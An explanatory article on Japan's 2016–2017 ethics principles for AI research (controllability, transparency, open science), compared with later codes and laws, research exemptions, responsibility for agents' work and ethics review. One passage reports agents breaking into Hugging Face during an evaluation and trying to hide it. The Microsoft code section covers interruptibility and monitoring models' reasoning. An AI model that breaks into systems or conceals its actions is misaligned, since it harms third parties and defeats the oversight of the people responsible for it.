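# Ethical principles for AI research and development: controllability, transparency of calculations and open science

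## What the principles say and where they come from

Ethical principles for AI research and development set out how people who build AI should work and what their systems should allow others to do. The Japanese government and two of its expert bodies drew up an early set in 2016 and 2017. Among other things, they wanted researchers to follow professional ethics, and people to be able to control AI systems and explain the calculations inside them. One of the bodies also wanted an environment that supports open science, the practice of making papers, data, code and models available for others to use and check.

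### Basic terms

Most present AI systems are built around a *model*, a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers through *training*, a procedure that runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, and changes the numbers slightly to reduce that error. The numbers that result after many repetitions are the model's *weights*. A model trained on X-rays may detect fractures well even though its code contains no rule for what a fracture looks like, which makes its output hard to explain. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it with further training.

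An *AI agent* is a system that uses a model to choose actions as well as produce answers. It may run commands, open web pages or send messages, then use the results to choose its next step, with little human input. An agent can therefore do damage while its developers are still testing it. Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what the system can reach.

Rules for AI research and development differ in who writes them and what happens to someone who breaks them. A *code of ethics* comes from a professional society, a conference or an employer and applies to its own members, authors or staff. A society may expel a member who breaks its code, and a conference may reject a paper. *Soft law* comes from a government or an international body and can address a whole field, but it is not legally binding and carries no penalties. If someone breaks an ordinary *law*,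 a court or regulator can impose a fine, damages or a ban. In February 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society, published ethical guidelines, which are a code of ethics. The government-sponsored principles of the same year are soft law.

### The proposal to the G7, April 2016

The science plan that Japan's cabinet adopted in January 2016 had already called on the state and learned societies to write ethics guidelines where advances in research made them necessary (quoted in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能と人間社会に関する懇談会*, 2016). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, had been holding expert meetings on networked AI since early 2015. The first group's twelve members came from engineering, economics and industry, and none were lawyers.

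Two weeks before the information ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies met in Takamatsu, Japan, The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that the Japanese government wanted international rules with which developers "will have to comply". The report described fears of programs that run out of control or leak personal information. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' one-page handout for the meeting, *Proposed Principles in “AI R&D Guideline”*, was less strict. It proposed discussions towards an international guideline that developers would take into account, and it listed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability.

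Sanae Takaichi, the minister, presented the eight principles on 29 April. According to The Japan Times' *Japan pushes basic AI rules at G-7 tech meeting* (2016), she told reporters that her colleagues had generally supported her call for further discussion, which is some way short of adopting the principles. In *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications wrote "we agreed" of data flows and cybersecurity but only "Japan proposed" of a study of networked AI and possible principles for its development. The joint declaration that the ministers of the G7 (2016) signed contains no AI principles. It lists AI among several emerging technologies whose research the ministers meant to encourage, and they promised in general terms to consider the social and economic implications.

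At the closing press conference, Takaichi said that the G7 should work with international bodies such as the OECD to develop the principles (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers’ Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). The 2017 guidelines later said that the G7 countries had "agreed" to continue leading this discussion. The safest reading of the documents from the meeting itself is that Japan made a proposal and nobody objected to discussing it further.

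### The Advisory Board's report, March 2017

In May 2016 a different part of the government, under the minister of state for science and technology policy, set up its own group. Its twelve members came from fields including engineering, philosophy, law and economics, and Yuko Harayama of the Cabinet Office's science council chaired it. An unofficial English translation of its findings, the Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society* (2017), is dated 24 March. Five of the twelve are also listed as members of the ministry's expert conference or its committees.

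The board worked from cases. It collected examples of AI in use, or likely to be in use soon, in transport, manufacturing, personal services such as medicine and finance, and conversation. It then looked for issues that recurred across them and sorted these under six headings, the last of which, section 4.6, is research and development. The demands in that section that matter most here are these:

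- Researchers and engineers must work "with a high level of professional ethics", observe the ethical codes and guidelines of their academic societies and organisations, and be accountable for doing so.
- Research should produce technologies that let people "control the safety features of AI technologies".
- Research should produce technologies that "explain the processes and logics of calculations inside AI technologies".
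- Research should produce interfaces that pass control smoothly from the AI to a human, especially in emergencies.
- The government should promote basic science and "create an environment that supports open science".

The board also wanted strong cybersecurity, technology that lets people choose how much personal data to share, ways to show users how much AI has influenced a decision, and a fair public account of benefits and risks.

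The demands apply to different people. Only professional ethics is a rule of conduct for individuals. Control, explanation and handover are research goals, capabilities the board wanted somebody to invent, so a team whose system cannot yet produce explanations has not broken any of the board's rules. Open science is a job for the government. This makes section 4.6 weaker than it first appears, though a project can still adopt the research goals.

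The English phrase "control the safety features" is also probably misleading, because it sounds like control over a part of the system, such as an emergency brake. In a Japanese draft from the Cabinet Office, dated January 2017, the same passage calls for technology that guarantees that people can control AI technology, and labels this controllability. The board could have narrowed the meaning between January and March, but the executive summary of the final report refers to making AI technologies themselves controllable, so the broad reading looks right. The January wording on handover is also broader. It covers switching control between people and AI, without specifying a direction or mentioning emergencies. The English version most obviously fits a self-driving car that meets a situation it cannot handle, but a driver also needs a safe way to give control back to the car.

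The board argued that basic research and open science would help a wider range of AI techniques to develop, and that this would contribute to the "advancement, robustness, and safety" of AI. At the time, AI was advancing mainly through machine learning (the training described above) and deep learning, the branch of it that uses many-layered networks, but other theories existed and the board expected new ones to emerge. It did not explain why a wider range of techniques would have these benefits. Presumably it thought that a society relying on one technique would be exposed everywhere to that technique's faults. The January draft had also called for open data, and had claimed a gain in robustness without mentioning safety.

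The board expected openness to make AI safer. Its report never weighed openness against safety, but this does not mean that the board examined the conflict and found none. In describing its method, the board said that it had not dealt with "anti-social or unexpected usage of AI technologies". Misuse is now the main reason people give for thinking that publishing a model can be dangerous. The board did warn, in a column on science fiction and superintelligence, that harmful people might use AI to damage society, but it did not connect the warning to open science.

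In the same column, the board wrote that existing AI performs only specific tasks, such as recognising images or speech, and that it thought it almost impossible for AI to set its own objective independently of its programmers. It called the chance that an AI with its own intentions would end the human race in the coming decades "quite low". General-purpose agents do not fit this description well, so applying section 4.6 to them extends it beyond the systems the board had in mind. The board also did not want to slow the field down, and the January draft compares its task to steering well without touching the brake.

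### The nine principles of July 2017

The ministry's experts, now called the Conference toward AI Network Society, had meanwhile expanded the one-page list into the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*, published on 28 July 2017. The guidelines' stated purpose is to protect users and stop risks from spreading, while increasing the benefits of AI systems that connect to one another over networks. The conference kept the eight principles, added collaboration, and attached a comment to each.

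| Principle | April 2016 proposal | July 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | (absent) | Pay attention to whether systems can connect and work together |
| Transparency | Ensure the ability to explain and verify the system's behaviour | Pay attention to the verifiability of inputs and outputs and the explainability of judgments |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | Pay attention to controllability |
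| Safety | Consider how to avoid danger to the lives and bodies of users and third parties | Consider how to avoid harm to life, body or property through moving parts or other devices |
| Security | Ensure robustness and dependability | Pay attention to security |
| Privacy | Consider how to avoid infringing the privacy of users and third parties | The same |
| Ethics | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy in research and development | The same |
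| User assistance | Consider how the system can help users and offer them choices | The same |
| Accountability | Achieve accountability to users and other stakeholders | Make efforts to fulfil accountability to users and other stakeholders |

In 2016 the ministry wrote of "ensuring" transparency, controllability and security, but in 2017 the conference used milder wording, asking developers to "pay attention" to them. Both texts are English versions of Japanese originals, so single words may not be reliable evidence, but the Japanese summary in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *報告書2017* (2017) uses the same mild verb. The 2017 principle of controllability also omits the words "by humans", and the comment on it allows for supervision by other trustworthy AI systems. None of the nine principles concerns open science. The conference described "innovative and open R&D activities" as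 a source of benefit, but the demand for open science comes from the March report.

The conference defined AI broadly, as software that can change its own outputs or programs in use, by learning or by other means, and as any system that contains such software. The other means include drawing inferences from data, so a model whose weights stay fixed after training appears to qualify. A "developer" is anyone who does research and development on AI systems, including a company that offers a network service using its own system. The draft does not cover work inside closed laboratories.

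The conference deliberately gave the text little legal force, calling it "non-regulatory and non-binding soft law". It reasoned that AI technologies were still being developed, so it was "NOT appropriate" (capitals in the original) to treat the principles as a step towards regulation. It also said that the guidelines should not hold back particular techniques or put an excessive burden on developers, and that they would need constant revision as the technology changed. An international forum that Japan held in March 2017 had tended towards the same view. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) makes clear that the text was also a draft by outside advisers. These advisers included managers from Google, IBM Japan, Microsoft Japan, Fujitsu and Hitachi.

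In his 2018 article *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, the Tokyo law professor Souichirou Kozuka calls the result "state-induced self-regulation", in which the government convenes the drafters and the industry decides whether to comply. He found no explicit reason in the draft for avoiding binding law and inferred one from the speed of development, but the preface does state the reason. He also noted that the drafters wrote nothing about enforcement and avoided the question of who pays when a system causes harm. Avoiding that question was in keeping with Japanese law, which has seldom made anyone liable without fault for a new technology (he names mining and nuclear damage as rare exceptions). Kozuka suspects that the drafters meant the principles as a "safe harbour", so that a developer who had followed them could at least show that it had no bad motive. He also saw a danger in so much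 emphasis on explanation, since a developer might argue that once it had explained the mechanism, users proceeded at their own risk.

Two members of the conference presented the draft to an international audience in October 2017, at a symposium that the OECD and the ministry jointly sponsored.

### What a researcher still has to settle

Anyone applying these texts to a project still has much to decide. The board told researchers to observe the codes of their societies and organisations, but a project may fall under several codes, as well as national guidelines and statutes, so researchers must work out which apply. The board expected universities, institutes and companies to set up review boards for AI "in the near future", but did not say what reviewers should examine or at what stage. Neither body gave a measure of controllability, so a team has to decide who must be able to stop the system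 or take it over, and how to test that they can. The conference suggested trials in a laboratory or sandbox before practical use, which would require a way to keep a capable system inside it.

Explaining "processes and logics" requires some idea of what counts as an explanation and a way to tell a true account from one that only sounds right. The conference wanted verifiable inputs and outputs without asking for source code or training data, and it is unclear how much a team must document before an outsider can check its work. The principle of open science does not specify what to publish or whether to release a model's weights, and the board gives no guidance on the risk of misuse. Neither body told researchers what to do if they discover a danger that their employer would prefer to keep quiet, or gave evidence that codes change behavior. Methods exist for each of these tasks, some supported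 by much better evidence than others.

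## Finding which codes and rules apply to a research project

The codes and rules that apply to a project depend mostly on who is doing the work, where the system will run, and whether anyone outside the laboratory can use it or be harmed by it. A learned society's code applies to its members from the start of the project. A statute may not apply until the group tests the system in public or releases it, and some of the best-known international texts place no direct duty on a university group.

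### The JSAI guidelines of 2017

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) published its guidelines the month before the Advisory Board finished its report. Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo engineer who chaired the society's ethics committee, also sat on the ministry's conference. According to Matsuo (2017), the committee wrote a draft in the first half of 2016 and opened it to discussion at the society's annual meeting that June, then to comments online. It finished a new version in December after hearing from ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee.

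Most of the nine articles contain ordinary professional duties, such as obeying the law, respecting privacy and being fair, but those on control and explanation are more specific. Under Article 5, members acknowledge "their responsibility in keeping AI under control" and always pay attention to "safety, controllability, and required confidentiality". Under Article 6, they must not make false or unclear claims, and must explain a system's technical limitations "truthfully and in a scientifically sound manner". This duty concerns honesty about what the system cannot do, so a researcher can meet it without being able to explain any single output. Article 7 adds a duty to verify the performance and impact of one's own technology, and to warn society of any danger. No article deals with publishing code, data or models, and the closest wording, "required confidentiality" in Article 5, is about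 keeping information private.

Members "shall undertake and comply with" the guidelines, but Matsuo wrote that the society did not intend to put them into practice immediately and had no pressing plan to check submitted papers or research projects against them. The committee mainly wanted to start a conversation with the public, and he quoted with approval a panellist, Shun Tutiya, who thought it important to first let people know that researchers "are not mad scientists". When the Advisory Board told researchers to observe the codes of their societies, the code of Japan's AI society was a few weeks old and had no procedure for checking compliance. A member should still take Articles 5 to 7 seriously, because they do not exempt laboratory work and so cover the period when most other texts do not apply.

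### The main texts compared

Many AI researchers fall under the codes of two larger societies, though neither code is mainly about AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, rewrote its code in 2018, and the engineering society IEEE revised its own in 2020.

Governments and international bodies produced the soft law. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, the same year an expert committee under China's science ministry issued ethical norms. The G7 issued its Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023.

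The EU AI Act of 2024 is a binding regulation. Japan also has a statute, the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), here called the Promotion Act. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the rest of the cabinet, issued the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. It is the closest thing Japan now has to a successor to the 2017 texts.

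| Text | Whom it addresses | Controllability | Transparency | Openness | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | Its members | "responsibility in keeping AI under control" | Explain technical limitations "truthfully" | Nothing on publishing | Code of ethics, with no checking procedure at launch |
| ACM code, 2018 | Computing professionals | No stop or override clause; systems with unpredictable risks need "frequent reassessment of risk" | "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" | Commends "free and open source software" | Code of ethics; the ACM can act against members |
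| IEEE code, 2020 | Its members | None by name; "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates" | "seek, accept, and offer honest criticism of technical work" | Code of ethics; IEEE can act against members |
| OECD principles, 2019, revised 2024 | Governments and "AI actors" | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | "transparency and responsible disclosure" | Governments should consider investing in "open science" | Soft law |
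| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Member states, with guidance for AI actors | AI "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" | "making intelligible and providing insight into the outcome of AI systems" | "open repositories" for publicly funded data and source code | Soft law |
| China's ethical norms, 2021 | People and organisations that manage, research, supply or use AI | AI "always under human control" (in translation) | Improve transparency and interpretability when designing algorithms | Encourages exchange across disciplines and borders | Soft law |
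| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Organisations developing the most advanced systems | None by name; assess risks such as "self-replicating" models | "Publicly report" capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Share safety information, but secure "model weights" | Soft law |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mainly those who supply AI systems or use them professionally | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively (Article 14) | Professional users must be able to "interpret a system's output" | Lighter duties for some open-source releases | Law, with fines |
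| Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, 2025 | Everyone, with special duties for research institutes and businesses | Use of AI "subject to a final decision made by a human" | "disclosing information and securing post-hoc verifiability" | No element on open science | Soft law issued under a statute |

International texts have become more specific about control. The OECD's 2019 principles contained nothing about stopping a system that misbehaves until the 2024 revision added a passage on overriding and decommissioning. China's norms give people a right to end an AI system's operation at any time.

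Japan's 2017 draft listed controllability as one of nine principles, but the 2025 guideline no longer lists it separately. The draft's comment on controllability gave shutting a system down, cutting it off from networks, or repairing it as countermeasures. The 2025 guideline has ten elements (human-centricity, fairness, safety, transparency, accountability, security, privacy, fair competition, AI literacy and innovation), and parts of controllability remain under other headings. Human-centricity includes the final human decision, safety covers harm to life, body and property, and developers must also try to prevent malfunctions.

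Together, these parts cover less than the old principle. The final human decision concerns the "scope and conditions" for using AI. A hospital that decides which patients a system may assess has made such a decision, but may still have no way to stop the system halfway through a shift. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters mentioned shutdown only as a security risk, when an attacker causes it, whereas the 2017 draft treated shutdown as a safeguard. The gap is smaller in practice because the guideline refers developers to international norms and standards, and because the government has since returned to the subject. In July 2026, *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) called for technical standards that build "control functions" into the design of models. Until such standards exist, a team that wants a Japanese text on controllability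 will find the 2017 draft more useful than its successor.

On transparency, the emphasis has shifted from explaining judgments to disclosing information, particularly about training data. The 2017 drafters did not ask anyone to disclose such data. By 2025 the guideline called it desirable for developers to respond "as much as possible" to requests for disclosure, and said they were expected to discuss such requests sincerely even when the data is a trade secret. This provision is clearly meant for the owners of copyrighted works, whom the guideline mentions repeatedly. The Advisory Board's original demand, an account of the calculations inside the system, appears only in a footnote on the importance of understanding how a system gets from input to output.

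The Advisory Board treated open science as a job for the government, as do the OECD and UNESCO. In 2023 the G7 code introduced a consideration against openness by listing model weights among the things a developer might need to secure. The Japanese guideline covers neither open science nor the security of model weights. The Japanese government supports openness elsewhere. Article 12 of the Promotion Act requires it to promote shared use of datasets and computing facilities, and its 2026 plan says it wants a trustworthy AI ecosystem that includes open-source and open-weight models. For research data, the government favours an "open and closed strategy" in the same plan, under which some data will stay private.

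Only the EU AI Act comes with fines. The Government of Japan can investigate cases in which improper research or use has harmed people's rights, and can give guidance and advice. Businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, while universities and other research institutes need only "endeavor to cooperate". The government must respect the independence of university researchers when it makes policy that affects them. A Japanese university group therefore faces very little legal pressure from AI-specific rules at home, although the government promises in its 2026 plan to keep reviewing Japan's Act.

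### Research exemptions

Most of the official texts exclude some research from their scope. The exclusions differ, so an experiment may be exempt under one text and covered by another.

The Conference toward AI Network Society used connection to a network to decide what its 2017 draft covered. The draft exempted work in a closed space, such as a laboratory or sandbox, provided that security there was "sufficiently ensured". The conference gave as its reasons respect for academic freedom and "the magnitude of the impact on society". The second reason applies only while the sandbox is secure, so a team that relies on the exemption should be able to show that it is. Read strictly, the exemption also means that the draft does not otherwise govern the risk assessments that its comment on controllability recommends running in closed spaces.

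The EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and this exemption can last for the whole life of a system. Article 2(8) exempts any research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, whatever its purpose, so a company can use it too. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions". In the preamble, the legislators explained that they wanted to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. They still expected researchers to follow "recognised ethical and professional standards", so codes of ethics remain relevant to exempt projects, although a statement in a preamble does not create a legal duty by itself.

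The word "sole" in Article 2(6) is likely to cause trouble. A university model that a spin-off company also sells does not qualify for the exemption. A model that its makers post online for anyone to use probably does not qualify either, though one could argue that the makers' purpose was purely scientific. An ordinary commercial AI product does not become exempt just because the customer is a scientist.

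The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Japan and the EU have both signed, but the convention creates duties only for states that ratify it, and it applies to researchers only through national law. It excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". This suits AI agents better than exempting all research before release, because it takes into account what an experiment could do to people. But the team has to predict those effects before it knows whether the convention applies.

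The 2025 Japanese guideline has no exemption clause. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters addressed its ten general elements to everyone, including research institutes, and wanted governance to cover every stage from research to use in society. The detailed duties in the second chapter, on matters such as user information and misuse, apply to research institutes only "when providing the developed AI to third parties", so an institute that keeps a system to itself has only the general elements to consider under the guideline. A footnote adds that universities deserve consideration for the autonomy of their researchers, as the Promotion Act requires.

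Exemptions that end at release made sense when an unreleased system could do little harm, but that assumption now looks doubtful. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, and at times tried to hide what they had done, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. Article 2(8) would probably cover such an evaluation if the model had not yet been released, because the EU defines real-world testing as trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, which does not include an escape from a sandbox. However, the exemption concerns only the AI Act. Laws on computer intrusion, data protection and damages contain no general exception for AI research, so they would still apply to a team whose agent breaks into somebody's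 server.

### Codes addressed to the AI itself

Article 9 of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence guidelines applies to AI itself, whereas all the duties described so far fall on people or organisations. It requires AI to abide by the other articles "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". Matsuo compared this to the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He thought that a public which had grown up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon could easily imagine machines as members of society, and he noted that people in the EU were discussing legal personhood for robots. Article 9 included no method for making a machine comply, and Matsuo said it was there to provoke discussion.

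Developers now have at least a partial method, because language models (models trained on large amounts of text) can be trained to follow rules written in ordinary prose. A developer writes down how the model should behave, produces or grades example answers using that text, and trains the model on the results. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, and the 2026 version ranks not undermining human oversight above being helpful. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out a "chain of command" in which the company's own rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, and then instructions from users.

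On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers its in-house MAI models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code takes precedence over the policies of the operator (the business running the model), which in turn take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither operators nor users can override the "Human Control Requirements". These require a model to respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down, and to stay within its authorised scope. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model should fail a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule.

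The draft also covers a form of transparency that none of the texts in the table mentions. It bars models from communicating in ways that people cannot readily understand, either in their written reasoning or in messages to other agents. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that this is so researchers or automated systems can monitor how the models work. Microsoft says it is willing to give up some generality, autonomy or capability to keep control.

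Microsoft's plan for testing compliance is at an early stage. InfoCom reports that the company has picked out 15 basic behaviours and divided each into smaller attributes that evaluators can score. One scenario tests whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without deciding on its own to undo the steps it has already completed. Another tests whether it declines to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user. The published examples are conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its own models. Conversations are a reasonable way to check what a model says about control, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do with a network connection and several hours to work.

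Microsoft has also not used the code to train its current models, so there is no trained model to examine yet. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company will hold a six-week public consultation, then publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The September text is therefore a statement of intent, and a project that cites it should give the date of the version.

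Microsoft and the JSAI disagree about the status of AI. The JSAI offered AI a conditional place in society. Microsoft declares that its models are "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for them, while Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about whether Claude could have moral status, as The Indian Express notes. The disagreement could also affect how models behave. Under Article 7, JSAI members who identify a danger must warn all of society, and Article 9 extends this duty to AI. An MAI model that contacted the press about a danger on its own initiative would presumably be outside its authorised scope. Developers who want a model to follow professional ethics therefore have to decide which professional duties it should carry out.

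A research group can best treat these codes as information about one component of its system. A group that builds an agent on a Microsoft model through Microsoft's own service would be an operator, and could customise the agent's behaviour only within the code. A group that downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and may deliberately or accidentally weaken any rules the original developer put in. It should test the resulting agent rather than rely on the rules published for the original model.

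### Who answers for research that agents do

AI agents now do some of the research. The Government of Japan wrote in its 2026 plan that AI coding had made it possible for AI to create AI, and that agents were beginning to run entire operations in fields including research and development. A research group that uses agents this way may end up with code and results that no person produced line by line.

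None of the texts makes the agent answerable. UNESCO's member states agreed that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility "to physical persons or to existing legal entities". The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters defined accountability as something individuals and organisations take on for their own actions and decisions. Article 9 of the JSAI guidelines gives AI duties but sets no consequence for breaking them. The 2017 draft by the Conference toward AI Network Society is the most direct, because it counts "R&D using AI systems" as part of a developer's work. Under that definition, someone who sets an agent to work on a new model is the developer of whatever the agent produces.

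Deciding who should be held responsible is harder. It could be the researcher who set the task, the institution that employs the researcher, or the company that trained the underlying model. The Government of Japan warned in its 2026 plan that agents blur "the locus of responsibility" and told organisations to clarify it, but did not say where it should lie. The case for holding the researcher responsible is that he or she chose the task, the tools and the permissions, and could have chosen narrower ones. But the researcher may have had no way to foresee a fault in the model, and cannot have reviewed everything the agent did.

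The more persuasive default is that the group that ran the agent is liable to injured third parties, and can then seek compensation from the model's developer if the model was defective. A third party can identify the group far more easily than it can trace a fault to the training data. However, this default could discourage small groups from using agents at all, and courts have had little chance to test it.

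Requiring a final human decision does not solve the problem on its own. If an agent proposes several hundred changes in a day and one tired person approves them all, the human decision is only a formality. Before a run begins, a group can record who granted the agent its permissions, who can stop it, and who will review its results and accept or reject them. It can also limit the volume of work to what the reviewer can examine. No text in the table explicitly requires such a record, but without one the group will find it hard to meet the accountability provisions in any of them.

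### A worked example

Suppose a group at a Japanese university further trains an open-weight model to build an agent that fills in web forms for people who find them difficult. Some members of the group belong to the JSAI and one belongs to the ACM. The group plans to test the agent on live websites and then offer its weights to anyone in Japan or the EU.

**Training on closed machines.** Each society's code of ethics applies immediately to its members as individuals. The JSAI members must pay attention to controllability, and the ACM member must be open with the appropriate parties about the system's limitations. For colleagues who belong to no society, the university's own rules are the only equivalent. The ten general elements of the 2025 guideline apply to the whole group, but the detailed duties do not, since nobody else has the system yet. The 2017 draft does not cover this stage as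 long as the machines are secure. Under Article 2(8), the EU AI Act does not apply either. Copyright law, data protection law and the licence of the original model apply throughout, and at this stage the group will probably need to pay more attention to them than to any AI-specific text.

**Testing on live websites.** The 2017 draft applies to the project once the group connects the agent to the internet. The group should already have assessed the risks in a closed space, and should now check that a person can monitor the agent and shut it down. The 2025 guideline changes little if only the group's own staff use the agent. If the group gives outside volunteers access, it is arguably providing AI to third parties, and it would be safer to follow the detailed duties from then on.

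If the tests involve people in the EU, the group can no longer rely on the exemption in Article 2(8), which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Its duties then depend on what the agent is for. The Act has a special procedure for real-world tests of systems on its list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and access to public benefits. The procedure includes an approved test plan, informed consent from participants, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An agent that only helps a person complete a form is probably not high-risk, but one that a public authority uses to decide who receives a benefit would be. For a system outside the high-risk list, losing the exemption adds few duties beyond the general prohibitions. The group might also argue that Article 2(6) covers the trial as pure science, but that argument is weak because the group already plans to release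 the agent for general use. The Council of Europe convention works through national law, and its exemption would be in doubt for any trial in which the agent handles real applications and could deprive someone of a benefit.

In Japan, offering the weights clearly makes the group a provider of AI to third parties. It should give users the information that the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters listed: how the system works and where it fails, what users must not do with it, how the group collected its training data, and how far to trust the output. It should also assess how criminals could misuse the agent, for instance to submit fraudulent applications in bulk. The footnote on universities softens these expectations, and there is no fine for ignoring them.

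Under the EU AI Act, the group must first determine whether it is placing anything on the EU market. The Act's definition covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", including supply free of charge. A university that posts weights for other scientists can fairly argue that it is not engaged in commerce. The argument is weaker if the university also sells support or releases the weights jointly with a company. The Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU who place systems or models on its market, so being based in Japan does not exempt the group.

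If the release counts, the group needs to know whether it is supplying a system for a particular purpose, a general-purpose model, or both. Suppliers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source releases. Someone who only trains an existing model further does not automatically take on these duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating that person as the supplier of a new model only if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A university group will rarely reach that level. If the group also releases the finished agent, it should check the rules for systems separately, starting with whether the agent's advertised purpose is on the high-risk list.

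The Hiroshima code is unlikely to apply at any stage, because the G7 wrote it for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. These organisations can include universities. The published rules for Claude or the MAI models do not apply unless the group built on one of those models.

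## Getting a project reviewed before the work begins

A group that knows which codes apply to it still has to judge whether its own plan meets them, and it may miss problems that an outsider would notice. In 2017, the Advisory Board predicted that review boards would be set up. It called them Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), the American name for committees that approve research on human beings, and mentioned reports that a private company was already organising one. The prediction did not oblige anyone to act, so a Japanese team should ask its own institution which committee, if any, will review an AI project without human participants.

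### Why ordinary ethics boards miss much AI work

Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. They protect the people being experimented on. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains why this leaves out most AI research in the United States. The federal rules are usually read as covering only research that studies people. If a team trains a model on existing records to rank loan applicants, its subject is an algorithm and the people who may later be refused loans take no part in the study, so many boards will decline to review the project.

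Even when a project has human participants, the federal rules say that a review board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when it weighs the risks. In an experiment on AI persuasion, the board would check that the volunteers had consented and that their data was safe, but it would not ask who might use the persuasive model afterwards.

Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies. Bernstein and colleagues describe this approach as rare.

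### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford University designed a review for the harms that IRBs leave out. They had no legal power to make anyone take part, so an AI institute at the university agreed to hold back its grants until the review was complete.

1. Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and say how their own design applies them.
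2. The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and forwards the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the scores.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most. It clears some projects and asks the others to respond.
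5. The panel's chairs discuss the responses with the researchers, by email or in a meeting, until the plan is acceptable or the panel gives up on it.
6. The panel makes a recommendation and the institute takes the final decision. The panel then looks at the project again each year, as part of the annual grant report.

One team from medicine and electrical engineering wanted to develop a noninvasive way to detect stress at work. The researchers saw that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but wrote only that they would take privacy and user agency seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team then explained how it would protect its own data, but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. Finally, the team promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although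 the promise would do little to restrain employers who ignored the papers.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond, and eventually supported every one. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and heard back from 23 projects. All were willing to go through the process again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. Interviews with 16 researchers from 15 projects suggested a smaller effect. Four could name something concrete they had changed, including an engineer who was reorganising a project on buildings and well-being around privacy. Six expected the review to affect their work later, and five thought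 it had changed nothing. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that worried the panel.

The four concrete changes are probably better evidence than the 58%, because researchers can easily say in a survey that a review was useful. But the changes may understate the effect, since some projects had barely started. The study had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand. Some researchers had also applied for the grant because it came with an ethics review. Nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. The review seems to be an easy way to get researchers to notice risks, but the evidence that it changes what they build is weaker.

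### Review by conferences

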